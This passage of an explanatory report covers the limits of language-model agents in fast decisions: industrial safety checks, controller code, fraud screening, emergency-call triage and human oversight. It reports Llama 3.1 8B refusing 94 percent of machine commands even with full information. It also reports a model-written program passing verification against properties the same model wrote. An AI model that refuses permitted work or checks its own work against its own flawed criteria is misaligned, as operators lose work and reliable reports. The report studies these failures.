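Whatever method a validator uses, it needs the information that determines whether a command is safe. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, give the example of an operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" for a machine with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone reaching in. The command is safe if the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but if someone has broken a beam, the machine must not turn, even though the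 operator typed the same command.

A judge that sees only this text can't be right in both cases. If it always gives the same answer to the same text, it is wrong once. If it answers at random and allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q when the curtain is clear and 1 − q when it isn't:

expected number of correct answers = q + (1 − q) = 1

The result is one correct answer out of two on average, however capable the model is.

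Ordinary accuracy can hide this. Of the 50 test cases, 33 were unsafe, so a model that refused everything would score 66 percent and one that allowed everything would score 34 percent. Two of the models did one or the other when they saw only the text. Taukoor and colleagues also use a paired score, which counts a pair only if the model allows the safe case and refuses the unsafe one, so both of those models score zero. A model that guesses independently on each case, allowing it with probability q, gets a pair right with probability q × (1 − q), which is at most a quarter.

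The table shows how many of the 15 pairs each model got right as the researchers added the safety rules and then the state of the machine.

| Model | Text only | With rules | With rules and machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

When the prompts left out the machine's state, both prompts in a pair were identical, so the few successes were luck. Mistral 7B got four pairs right, which is about what guessing would produce. But it almost always gave the same answer when a prompt was repeated, and it also got four pairs right after the researchers swapped the two states, so it was probably using the information in those cases. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94 percent of the commands even when it had all the information it needed.

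The researchers wrote the test's commands and most of its rules, chose the machine states and tried four fairly small open models, so the scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would make such mistakes. The proof doesn't depend on those choices, and it also applies to safety filters that read only the text of a request. Llama Guard 3, one such filter, flagged none of the 28 commands in a group whose safety depended on the machine's state.

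An ordinary program that applied the rules to the machine's state got all 15 pairs right. This was inevitable because the same rules defined the right answers, but it shows that this final check doesn't need a language model. The models also received complete and current readings, which a slow agent would not have. A hand moving at 1.6 metres a second takes a quarter of a second to reach moving parts 40 centimetres behind the light curtain. A reading taken two seconds ago can't protect that person, so the controller itself must check the curtain continuously.

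### Controller programs written in advance

A language model can also write the controller's program before any fault occurs, as in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, but such programs still contain mistakes. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested programs for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run most factory equipment. The benchmark has 100 simulated tasks, such as positioning a table or moving a workpiece, and 473 combinations of task and operating conditions.

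One program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes more slowly than expected, the lift rises without the workpiece. A check of the code alone can miss this mistake, because the commands are in the right order but the assumption about how fast the gripper closes is wrong.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of the easy cases, which involve one basic function, but in only 25 percent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Kim and colleagues counted safety violations separately because a program could finish its task and still be unsafe. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety constraint in 65 percent of the hard motion-control runs and 32 percent of the hard material-handling runs. Among programs that passed a check of their format and connections, 37 percent of cases still ended in failure or a safety violation.

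More elaborate methods that checked and revised the code did not consistently improve the results. One of them produced a program that would not release a workpiece until the receiver confirmed it had arrived, although the receiver could only confirm this after the release. The program passed verification because the model had also written the properties to be verified, and they contained the same misunderstanding.

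These scores probably understate what an engineer could achieve with a simulator, because in the direct tests each model had one attempt and couldn't try out its program. However, nobody has compared PLCWorld's simulated equipment with measurements from real machines. In *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, Kersting and Benndorf (2026) demonstrated a programming assistant on a small sorting machine. An engineer must confirm every transfer of code to the controller. Kersting and Benndorf also had to explain the machine's physical layout to the model, because the list of signals didn't show it, and they haven't yet measured how well the assistant works.

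### Which faults leave enough time

In the distillation plant that Vyas and Mercangöz simulated, the most urgent fault was the loss of the pump that returns liquid to the column, which stopped the plant after 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm this fault, which would leave an agent just under five minutes. GPT-5 nano's average decision would be fast enough, whether it used the rules (28 seconds) or the simulation (118 seconds). Qwen3 8B with the simulation averaged 336 seconds, which would be too late, but in the table its decisions are counted as instant.

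A model can also take longer to decide when the equipment keeps running while it works. In an earlier experiment with two small heaters, reported in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), decisions took 12 seconds on average in a simulation that paused for the model, but 34 seconds on the real heaters, and up to 73. The temperature kept changing while the model worked, so more proposals failed the check and the model had to try again. If GPT-5 nano's 118 seconds grew in the same proportion, its answer would take almost five and a half minutes and come too late for the failed pump. An ordinary feedback controller, tested on the heaters for comparison, kept the temperature closer to the target than GPT-3.5 did.

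The table compares several deadlines with an agent that needs between 30 seconds and two minutes.

| Situation | Time available | Is the agent fast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen vent slowly losing capacity | 168 minutes | Yes |
| Leaking drum | 36 minutes | Yes |
| Failed pump at the distillation column | 7 minutes, including detection | Yes, if it needs few retries |
| Refinery steam above 280°C, before the safety function acts | 5 minutes | Only if the steam cools quickly afterwards |
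| The refinery's safety function | 72 seconds, including the sensor and valve | No |
| Fuel valves on a ship's boiler | 4 seconds | No |
| Hand through a light curtain | A fraction of a second | No |

These agents are thus fast enough to reduce a plant's throughput, change its operating mode or adjust its targets when a fault develops over many minutes. They are too slow for emergency shutdowns and for protecting people near moving machinery. Even when an agent is fast enough, a fixed rule is better if the right response is always the same, as with a standby pump, because the rule is faster and engineers can test it completely. An agent is more useful when a fault affects several units at once, as with the leaking drum, and nobody has worked out the response in advance.

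## Tests on recorded payments and emergency calls

Banks and ambulance services keep records of millions of real cases, so they depend less on simulated ones than factories do. In a retrospective test, researchers give a model past cases without their outcomes and compare its decisions with what happened. If 500 of last month's payments were fraudulent and the model flags 300 of them, its recall is 60 percent. If it also flags 100 honest payments, its precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) is 75 percent.

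Such a test is cheap and puts no customer at risk, but the recorded outcomes are often missing, late or wrong.

### Missing and late outcomes

Banks rarely learn whether a payment they blocked was actually fraudulent. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court can see whether a released defendant returns for trial but not whether a detained one would have. If a test counts every blocked payment as fraud, a model that blocks the same legitimate payments as the old system is scored as correct on them.

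Frauds that nobody noticed cause the opposite problem, because they are recorded as honest payments. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse company data, includes a simulated delivery firm whose thieves are all known. The firm's risk software warned 659 couriers in half a year and deactivated the accounts of 203. Of those 203, 199 were thieves, so deactivation was strong evidence of theft. But 254 of the 456 couriers it never deactivated were thieves too, so an active account was almost no evidence of honesty.

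*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) simulated 1.56 million instant euro payments to measure the gap between criminal payments and those confirmed as criminal. A payment was confirmed only if an older rule-based system flagged it and an investigator agreed, and only 14.5 percent of criminal payments met both conditions. If a new model caught one of the unconfirmed criminal payments, that would be counted as a false alarm.

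Even frauds that customers do report can take a long time to appear. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model at the payments company Ant International, where chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute) can arrive months after the purchase. Suppose a model flags 1,000 payments and 600 are fraudulent. If customers have reported only 70 percent of those frauds when the model is tested, its precision will appear to be 42 percent instead of 60. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that frauds that come to light quickly may differ from the rest, so waiting only for the early reports doesn't solve the problem. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), delay alone only makes an estimate out of date, but the estimate becomes biased when the model's decision or the outcome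 itself affects which outcomes are seen.

A bank can remove much of that bias by having analysts investigate a random sample of payments, whatever the model decided about them. It still has to wait for the results, and by then the fraud may have changed. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no amount of old evidence can establish today's risk without an assumption about how fast the risk changes. The same records are compatible with a world in which every payment approved today is honest and one in which every such payment is fraudulent. Deng therefore allows a model to act alone only if:

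upper estimate of the error rate from audits + assumed rate of change × average age of the audits ≤ permitted error rate

Suppose a bank permits 1 percent of automatic approvals to be fraudulent and assumes that this share can rise by 0.1 percentage points a month. If its audits are six months old on average, they must show an error rate below 0.4 percent. By the testing rule for failure-free demands, that takes about 750 audits without an error, compared with 300 if the evidence were fresh. If the audits are ten months old, no number of them is enough. (Deng's full method needs more audits than this, because it tests many thresholds at once.)

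Audits also take analysts' time, which automation is supposed to save. In simulations on three public datasets, with no allowance for change, Deng's method automated between 67 and 84 percent of decisions. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many eventually increased the total workload.

### Testing on later payments

Researchers often divide recorded payments at random into training and test sets. The model then trains partly on payments made after the ones it has to judge. If a thief used a stolen card ten times in one day, some of those payments may land in the training set and make the others easy to recognise. A bank screening a live payment has no later payments to train on, so a fair test trains the model on earlier payments and tests it on later ones.

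*A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (Uddin, 2026) compared both methods on 590,540 online payments from the public IEEE-CIS dataset. It measured each method's AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen fraudulent payment higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

| Model | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, a neural network that reads sequences | 0.921 | 0.858 |
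| XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees | 0.902 | 0.900 |

A bank that relied on the random split would have chosen the model that did worse on later payments. According to Uddin, the LSTM declined because it relies on sequences that shift as fraudsters change tactics.

Information from the future can also slip in through programming errors. Abolfadl found three mistakes in the code that summarised each account's history, all of which had passed review. One treated payments made in the same millisecond as earlier payments. An automatic test for such mistakes, which any bank could copy, replaced all later payments with different ones and checked that no earlier value changed.

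A time-ordered test shows how well a model handles changes that happened without it, but not how criminals would respond to the model. If a new system refuses transfers above €900, thieves may switch to €850, but the recorded payments won't reflect that switch.

### The base rate and a budget for false alarms

In October 2026, Bourla tested a model on the last fifth of the same IEEE-CIS payments (*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces*, 2026). Bourla set the threshold using a false-positive budget, which is the largest share of honest payments the system may flag. The budget was 0.15 percent, but the system flagged 0.167 percent.

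| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,141 | 2,923 |
| Honest | 190 | 113,854 |

The model caught 28.1 percent of the frauds (its recall), but 85.7 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision).

That precision depends on how common fraud was in the data, where 3.4 percent of payments were fraudulent. For any other base rate:

precision = recall × base rate / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

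The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to a million payments. The lowest base rate is the observed share of Brazil's instant payments that banks accept as fraudulent after a complaint. It comes from *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of those payments.

| Base rate | Frauds caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4% | 9,661 | 1,609 | 85.7% |
| 0.1% | 281 | 1,664 | 14.4% |
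| 0.0056% | 16 | 1,666 | 0.9% |

When the base rate of fraud is lower, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but there are far fewer frauds to catch. To keep a precision of 85.7 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent, the model would have to flag about one thirty-sixth as many honest payments without missing any more frauds. A bank should therefore recalculate any published precision using its own base rate.

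Limiting the total number of interventions has a similar effect. Han and colleagues report that Ant International intervenes in 0.5 percent of payments. If 0.1 percent were fraudulent, at least four in five interventions would affect honest customers, even if the model caught every fraud.

Whether Bourla's result is good enough depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Bourla counts a false alarm as 13 times as harmful as a missed fraud, because a wrongly refused customer may leave for good. With that weighting, the model's errors add up to a harm score of 5,393, which is worse than the 4,064 from flagging nothing. A much stricter threshold, which catches 230 frauds with 11 false alarms, lowers the score to 3,977. A bank that considers a missed fraud worse than a needless refusal would judge the original setting better than flagging nothing.

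A better model would not remove the delay in confirming fraud. Bourla also looked at fraud rings, which use one device with many cards in short bursts. When the payments were divided among ten simulated institutions and fraud was confirmed after a day, 78 percent of ring payments took place before any institution had confirmed the ring. With a seven-day delay, 89 percent did.

### Where the time goes in a 200-millisecond budget

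An instant euro transfer must finish within ten seconds, including the time taken by both banks and the network between them, which leaves little time for a fraud check. Abolfadl set a 200-millisecond limit on 99th-percentile latency and timed each stage over 2,000 simulated payments.

| Stage | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the account's history | 1.84 ms | 4.67 ms |
| Assembling links between accounts | 0.00 ms | 0.01 ms |
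| Running the model | 0.42 ms | 1.78 ms |
| Explaining the alarm | 0.00 ms | 1.87 ms |
| Finding what would have changed the decision | 0.00 ms | 3.59 ms |
| Other | 0.17 ms | 0.46 ms |
| Total | 2.71 ms | 7.97 ms |

The stage times in the last column don't add up to the total because different stages were slowest on different payments. Fetching the history took longer than running the model. The two explanation stages have a median of zero because the system explained only the 98 payments it flagged.

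The usual way to explain a decision is to remove one input at a time and see how the score changes. This took 576 milliseconds, almost three times the total time allowed. Abolfadl therefore trained a smaller model to imitate the results, which took 2.4 milliseconds. The fast explanations closely matched the slow ones, but there was usually only one earlier payment to choose from, so they could hardly differ. The quality of the fast explanations is still unknown.

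The total is well within the time limit, though a real bank would take longer. Abolfadl's system kept both the model and the account histories in one program on a laptop processor, whereas a bank may have to query several databases over a network. The timings are also for a model made of decision trees. A neural network that uses transfers between accounts ranked suspicious payments much better, but Abolfadl neither deployed it nor measured its latency.

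Preparing a tested model for use can change its decisions. When Abolfadl converted the tree model to a portable file format, the average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but alarms rose by 12 percent, from 6,458 to 7,232. The new format rounded numbers more coarsely, and the threshold was so low (about 0.0004) that rounding pushed hundreds of payments across it. A bank should therefore repeat the retrospective test on the exact software it will run.

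### Why language models get only the ambiguous payments

A language model would take several times the 200 milliseconds available. In *SR-Fraud*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) propose a system for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase in which a fast classifier screens every payment and passes only the risky or ambiguous ones to a language-model agent. The agent sees the payment and up to 15 earlier ones by the same user, and returns a risk level from 1 to 5 without writing out its reasoning. A level of 4 or 5 results in a block.

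A second agent works offline. Once a week it reviews decisions that turned out to be wrong and proposes rules, such as blocking level-3 payments with certain features. An ordinary program checks each rule against past outcomes before the rule takes effect. In live use, the system would block level-4 payments, leaving their true outcomes unknown, so the program estimates those outcomes from similar level-3 payments that went through.

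Tan and colleagues replayed nine weeks of payments in time order and withheld each week's outcomes until two more weeks had passed. The table compares the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with CatBoost, a standard decision-tree classifier. Each system blocked 982 of the 16,140 payments. Company policy kept the absolute scores secret, so the table gives differences in percentage points.

| System | Precision | Recall | 90% of answers within |
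|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, trained once | reference | reference | 0.1 s |
| CatBoost, retrained monthly | +3.8 | +4.6 | 0.1 s |
| SR-Fraud | +6.8 | +8.2 | 2.0 s |

The agent did better than the classifier trained once, but its small lead over the retrained classifier could have been due to chance. It typically answered in 1.3 seconds, at least 13 times as long as the classifier took. When the same model reasoned step by step, it took 47 seconds, far too long for an instant transfer.

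Cost is the other reason to send the agent only a few payments. At 1.82 cents per call, checking a million payments a day would cost $18,200, but checking the most doubtful 1 percent would cost $182. Tan and colleagues also trained a small open model that the company can run itself. It gave 90 percent of its answers within 0.94 seconds and detected fraud about as well. Switching to a newer commercial model didn't help, because Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 each caught a smaller share of the frauds than its predecessor.

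The agent was most useful against a new attack. In the eighth week, criminals made 206 small fraudulent payments in a coordinated burst. When the systems blocked equal numbers of payments, SR-Fraud's recall on the burst was 34.5 percentage points higher than the recall of the classifier trained once. Retraining the classifier monthly raised its recall by 10.2 points. The agent could recognise the unusual behaviour from each user's recent payments without having seen a confirmed example. However, this result comes from a single burst, and future attacks may look different.

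The replay doesn't measure the error rate of the whole chain. The sample contained only payments that Coinbase's existing system had allowed, with honest ones deliberately undersampled. Coinbase also doesn't disclose which payments it would pass to the agent. The recorded histories still included payments that the agent would have blocked.

### Emergency calls and later diagnoses

The recorded outcome of an emergency call is usually a diagnosis that hospital doctors make hours later, using scans and examinations. A model may therefore be marked wrong for missing something that nobody could have heard on the phone.

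*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of a model on 2,980 calls to the emergency medical centre in Bergen, Norway. According to hospital diagnoses, 684 of the patients had had a stroke. The system transcribed each call, analysed the text, and combined the result with the patient's hospital history and prescriptions. The researchers divided the calls into three parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other two.

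The model recognised 551 of the 684 strokes, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 80.6 percent. It also raised 468 false alarms among the 2,296 other calls, so 54 percent of its alarms were for actual strokes.

Strokes made up 23 percent of these calls, far more than in practice. The Bergen centre handles about 56,000 medical calls a year, and in 2018 and 2019 it was the first to assess about 415 of the study's stroke patients a year. With the same error rates, the model would find about 335 strokes a year and raise about 11,300 false alarms, or 31 a day. Only about 3 percent of its alarms would be right. This estimate is rough, partly because the test left out children and calls about pregnancy or mental illness. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm prompts the call handler to ask two more questions, but sending up to 31 extra ambulances a day would be a heavy load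 for a region of 470,000 people.

The choice of calls may also have made the task easier. All the calls without a stroke came from 2022, but more than half of the stroke calls came from 2019. The model could have learned differences between the years, such as callers mentioning Covid, and used them as evidence against a stroke. A test on calls from a single later year would show whether it did.

The study also doesn't show whether the model recognises strokes better than the operators who answer the calls. It recognised nine of 14 strokes that they had missed, but 14 cases are too few to support a conclusion. Measuring the operators' performance is difficult too. In earlier work by the same group, operators' sensitivity was 63.4 percent when researchers counted only the codes they had selected, and 76.8 percent with a revised method that didn't rely on the codes alone.

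Most of the evidence on dispatch has similar weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026.

| Type of study | Number |
|---|---|
| Model developed and tested on past records | 11 |
| Existing system assessed afterwards from records | 2 |
| Simulated calls or scenarios | 3 |
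| Randomised trial | 2 |

Thirteen of the studies were retrospective. Only the two randomised trials, including one in Copenhagen, were prospective, following new calls as they came in. None of the 11 studies that developed a model tested it on independent data from elsewhere or checked its calibration, and Lee and colleagues rated all 11 as having a high risk of bias.

Overall accuracy can also hide the more dangerous errors. In one of the 11 studies, by Wang and colleagues, the model assigned the right urgency in 60.8 percent of cases, compared with 47.6 percent for call-centre specialists. The model did better because it overestimated urgency less often (31.1 percent of cases, compared with 45.7 percent), but it underestimated urgency more often (8.1 percent, compared with 6.7 percent).

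### Can stated confidence trigger escalation?

If a dispatch service wants to pass doubtful calls to a person, the simplest way to recognise them is to ask the model how confident it is.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) had each chatbot judge 112 invented psychiatric cases on a four-step scale, from routine care to immediate assessment, and rate its confidence. In 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5 percent), the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the case required, always with high confidence. A rule that handed off every case with lower confidence would have caught none of these errors.

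The chatbots gave high confidence ratings in 95.6 percent of all trials, so the ratings varied too little to be useful. Even if confidence had nothing to do with correctness, all 23 errors would come with high ratings more than a third of the time, so this result doesn't show that the chatbots were more confident when they were wrong.

The recommendation itself was a better signal. In all 23 errors, the chatbot chose the second-highest level, assessment within 24 to 48 hours. A rule that sent every such case to a person would have caught all of them. But the chatbots also gave this level to many less urgent cases. Based on the published error rates, the rule would refer about a third of all cases. A service would need enough clinicians to review these cases quickly, or the emergencies among them would be delayed.

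Escalation could also rely on the model's internal probabilities instead of stated ones, but these need checking too, because Gemma and Qwen were overconfident on typed questions. A service should check the model's calibration on the service's own past calls and count missed emergencies separately. In the psychiatric test, 763 of the 786 errors were over-triage, which is much less harmful than missing an emergency.

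The invented cases were easier than live calls in at least one respect, because each chatbot received every fact it needed in a single written message. The median message was 564 words long, which would take a caller almost four minutes to say at 150 words a minute. A real caller may begin with "she's acting strangely", fail to mention an overdose and hang up halfway through. The chatbots could not ask questions, and they did not have to deal with background noise or transcription errors.

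*ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) describes a test that is closer to a conversation. It uses records of 4,041 emergency-department visits and separates what a clinician knows at the start from what the patient will reveal only if asked. Facts that emerged later in the visit stay hidden. One model plays the clinician and another the patient, while a program records when each fact comes out. The study found that models that gathered information well did not consistently judge urgency well. A dispatch service would therefore have to test both abilities, using its own callers' voices and the time limits its call handlers face.

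## Experiments with people who supervise fast decisions

Tests on recorded cases measure the model alone, but in live use a person often makes the final decision. Depending on the deadline, a person can supervise an agent by approving each action beforehand (the strict meaning of "human in the loop"), interrupting actions that start without approval, or reviewing actions afterwards.

| Decision | Approval beforehand | Interruption | Review afterwards |
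|---|---|---|---|
| Instant euro transfer (10 seconds) | No | Not of that payment, though staff can switch the system off for later ones | Yes |
| Urgency of an emergency call (about a minute) | Yes, because a call handler is already on the line | Yes, by recalling the vehicle | Yes |
| Plant fault that takes over half an hour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refinery steam above 280°C (5 minutes) | Only if an operator is already watching | Only if an operator is already watching | Yes |
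| The refinery's safety function (72 seconds) | No | No | Yes, but it may act only once in years |

Even when a person has time to approve a decision, they may not improve it. The best evidence comes from two randomised trials in emergency dispatch.

### The Copenhagen trial

The Danish company Corti built a model that listens to emergency calls and estimates every second how likely it is that the patient's heart has stopped. The World Economic Forum's *This AI detects cardiac arrests during emergency calls* (2018) reported that the software could spot 95 percent of cardiac arrests, compared with about 73 percent for Copenhagen's dispatchers.

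The model's lead over dispatchers was smaller in a larger test. In *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019) ran the model on 108,607 recorded calls, of which 918 concerned a cardiac arrest. It recognised 84.1 percent of the arrests, compared with 72.5 percent for the dispatchers, and typically took 44 seconds to do so, compared with their 54. However, only 21 percent of the model's alarms were correct, compared with 33 percent of the dispatchers' suspicions.

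Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues then tested whether the same model helped dispatchers on live calls (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). The trial ran for 16 months from September 2018. Copenhagen's emergency service received 226,130 calls in that time, but the model processed only 169,049 because its servers were too small and kept going down.

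Whenever the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, a random number determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The researchers assigned 2,581 calls to the group with alerts and 2,661 to the group without. Dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could follow an alert or ignore it. After the researchers removed the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had started resuscitation before ringing, 654 confirmed cardiac arrests remained.

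| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.72 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher gave resuscitation instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 percentage points in recognition to a gain of about 7, so the alerts may still have helped.

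The model performed as well on live calls as on recordings. Across all the calls it processed, it recognised 85.0 percent of arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5 percent. If dispatchers had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognised the 22 arrests they missed and recognised the other 296 about 20 seconds sooner.

The trial's design explains part of the gap between these results. The researchers planned for a gain of ten percentage points, based on the model's lead in the earlier test. But the trial included only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5 percent of those arrests without help, so the gain could not have exceeded 9.5 points even if dispatchers had always followed the model.

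### Why the alerts changed so little

The most obvious explanation is false alarms. Of the alerts assigned to be shown, 82 percent were wrong, whereas the dispatchers' own suspicions were wrong less than half the time. People who get many false alarms tend to respond less to later alarms, an effect called alarm fatigue. But dispatchers saw an alert in only about one call in 65, so the low share of correct alerts probably mattered more than the total number of alerts.

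If the service had shown and followed every alert in both groups, it would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7 percent. That is about 28 extra urgent dispatches for each additional arrest recognised. A service that considers a missed emergency 50 times as harmful as a needless dispatch would accept this if it had enough ambulances.

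*To explain or not to explain?*, an analysis of the Copenhagen system, adds that the alert gave neither a reason nor a level of confidence, so dispatchers couldn't easily judge whether it was right. They were still responsible for the decision. Blomberg and colleagues wished they had trained the dispatchers more. They also suspected that dispatchers had learned from earlier alerts and so did better on calls where the alert was hidden. All of this is plausible, but Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no empirical study has investigated why the dispatchers didn't follow the alerts.

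### A later trial in Sweden

In the second trial, dispatchers mostly followed the software. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied cases in two Swedish regions when several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. The dispatcher selected the patients on screen and pressed a button. In a random half of cases, the software then marked the patient it rated most at risk. The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs were later found to be worst.

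Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3 percent of 660 situations with the software, compared with 62.5 percent of 585 without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7 percent of the time. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the software's choice in 80.9 percent of situations when they could see that choice, and in 54.0 percent when they couldn't. If they had always followed the software, an estimated 72.2 percent of their choices would have been correct. The software also seems to have saved time. The median time from pressing the button to dispatch was 96 seconds with it and 202 seconds without it.

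The software could improve decisions more here than in Copenhagen, because the dispatchers' own choices were only slightly better than chance. These dispatchers also asked for its advice, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted dispatchers during a call.

The Swedish result also casts doubt on one explanation for the Copenhagen result. The software showed its confidence by colour, but this did not help dispatchers tell good recommendations from bad ones. Its high-confidence choices were correct more often (78.5 percent, compared with 67.4 percent for the rest), but dispatchers followed both kinds about equally often (81.7 and 80.3 percent of the time).

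The benefit is uncertain. The researchers stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500, and the result (p = 0.047) is so close to the threshold that a different random seed in the analysis can make it statistically non-significant. Some dispatchers may also have repeated the comparison when the software gave no advice. Lee and colleagues rated the trial as having a high risk of bias and had some concerns about the Copenhagen trial too. The Swedish patients typically waited about 45 minutes for an ambulance, so the trial is weak evidence about decisions due within seconds.

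### Following a wrong recommendation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice and discount evidence against it. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the software didn't flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

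| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A firm that ignores this effect will overestimate how many errors its staff catch. Suppose an agent is wrong in 5 percent of cases. If reviewers corrected 82.3 percent of these errors, 0.9 percent of all decisions would still be wrong. If they corrected only 45.5 percent, 2.7 percent would still be wrong, about three times as many.

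Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. In both groups, people switched from their own answer to a wrong recommendation in fewer than one case in ten.

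In both studies, people gave their own answer before seeing the software's, which may be one reason the effect was smaller. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research which found that making people decide first reduces over-reliance. But the person then has to work through the whole case, which takes the time that automation was supposed to save.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. If a fraud analyst can confirm a block on a payment with one click but has to fill in a form to release it, more payments will probably stay blocked by mistake.

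These experiments may overstate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and not in four others. Those four all used experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer.

It is also unclear whether a deadline makes automation bias worse. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people skip checks more often when they have a lot to attend to. Yet *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that people under time pressure relied more on automation in some experiments and less in others.

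### Alarms and handovers in a control room

In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided 92 people, mostly chemical-engineering students, into four groups. The first had ordinary alarms, the second had alarms ranked by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had an AI system that detected faults early and listed the steps to take. Each person faced two fairly simple faults in a tank and a harder fault that set off a flood of alarms. For the harder fault, they had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, until a colleague in the field could repair its cooling.

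People using the AI system reacted to and fixed the simple faults faster than those using on-screen procedures. During the alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not make significantly fewer errors. With only 21 people left in each of these two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Ranking the alarms did reduce errors during the flood (p = 0.034). This result is weak too, because one or two of the comparison's 31 statistical tests would be expected to look significant by chance. Still, the AI system clearly helped only with the faults that people were most likely to handle without it. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* also reports that such a system reduced mental workload but might leave operators less aware of the plant's state as they come to depend on the system.

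The main guides to plant alarms are written for a slower pace than operators face in an alarm flood. EEMUA's publication 191 describes an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as manageable, and the American standard ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. Neither sets one response time for all alarms. Under ISA-18.2, engineers work out how long the operator has to act on each alarm before it is too late. An alarm does not protect the plant if it leaves less time than a person needs to respond, as Akintoye and Harrow concluded about their chemical plant.

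A person also needs time to understand the situation when automation suddenly hands over control. Most measurements of this time come from driving simulators. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found in 2017 that drivers under no time pressure took 2 to 26 seconds to resume control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering.

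A control-room operator would probably need longer than a driver, who can look up and see the road. The operator has to work out the plant's state from many readings and find out what the agent has already done. If that takes even 40 seconds, only 32 of the 72 seconds available to the refinery's safety function remain for deciding, acting and closing the valve.

### Does a person in the loop make a fast system safe?

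People who want a human in the loop expect that person to catch the software's mistakes. How well this works depends on whether action requires the person's approval, or whether that approval is enough for action but not required. The recorded calls from Copenhagen can be used to compare these two rules, if the person and the software each stick to their original judgement.

| Who must suspect an arrest | Arrests recognised, out of 918 |
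|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 665 (72.4%) |
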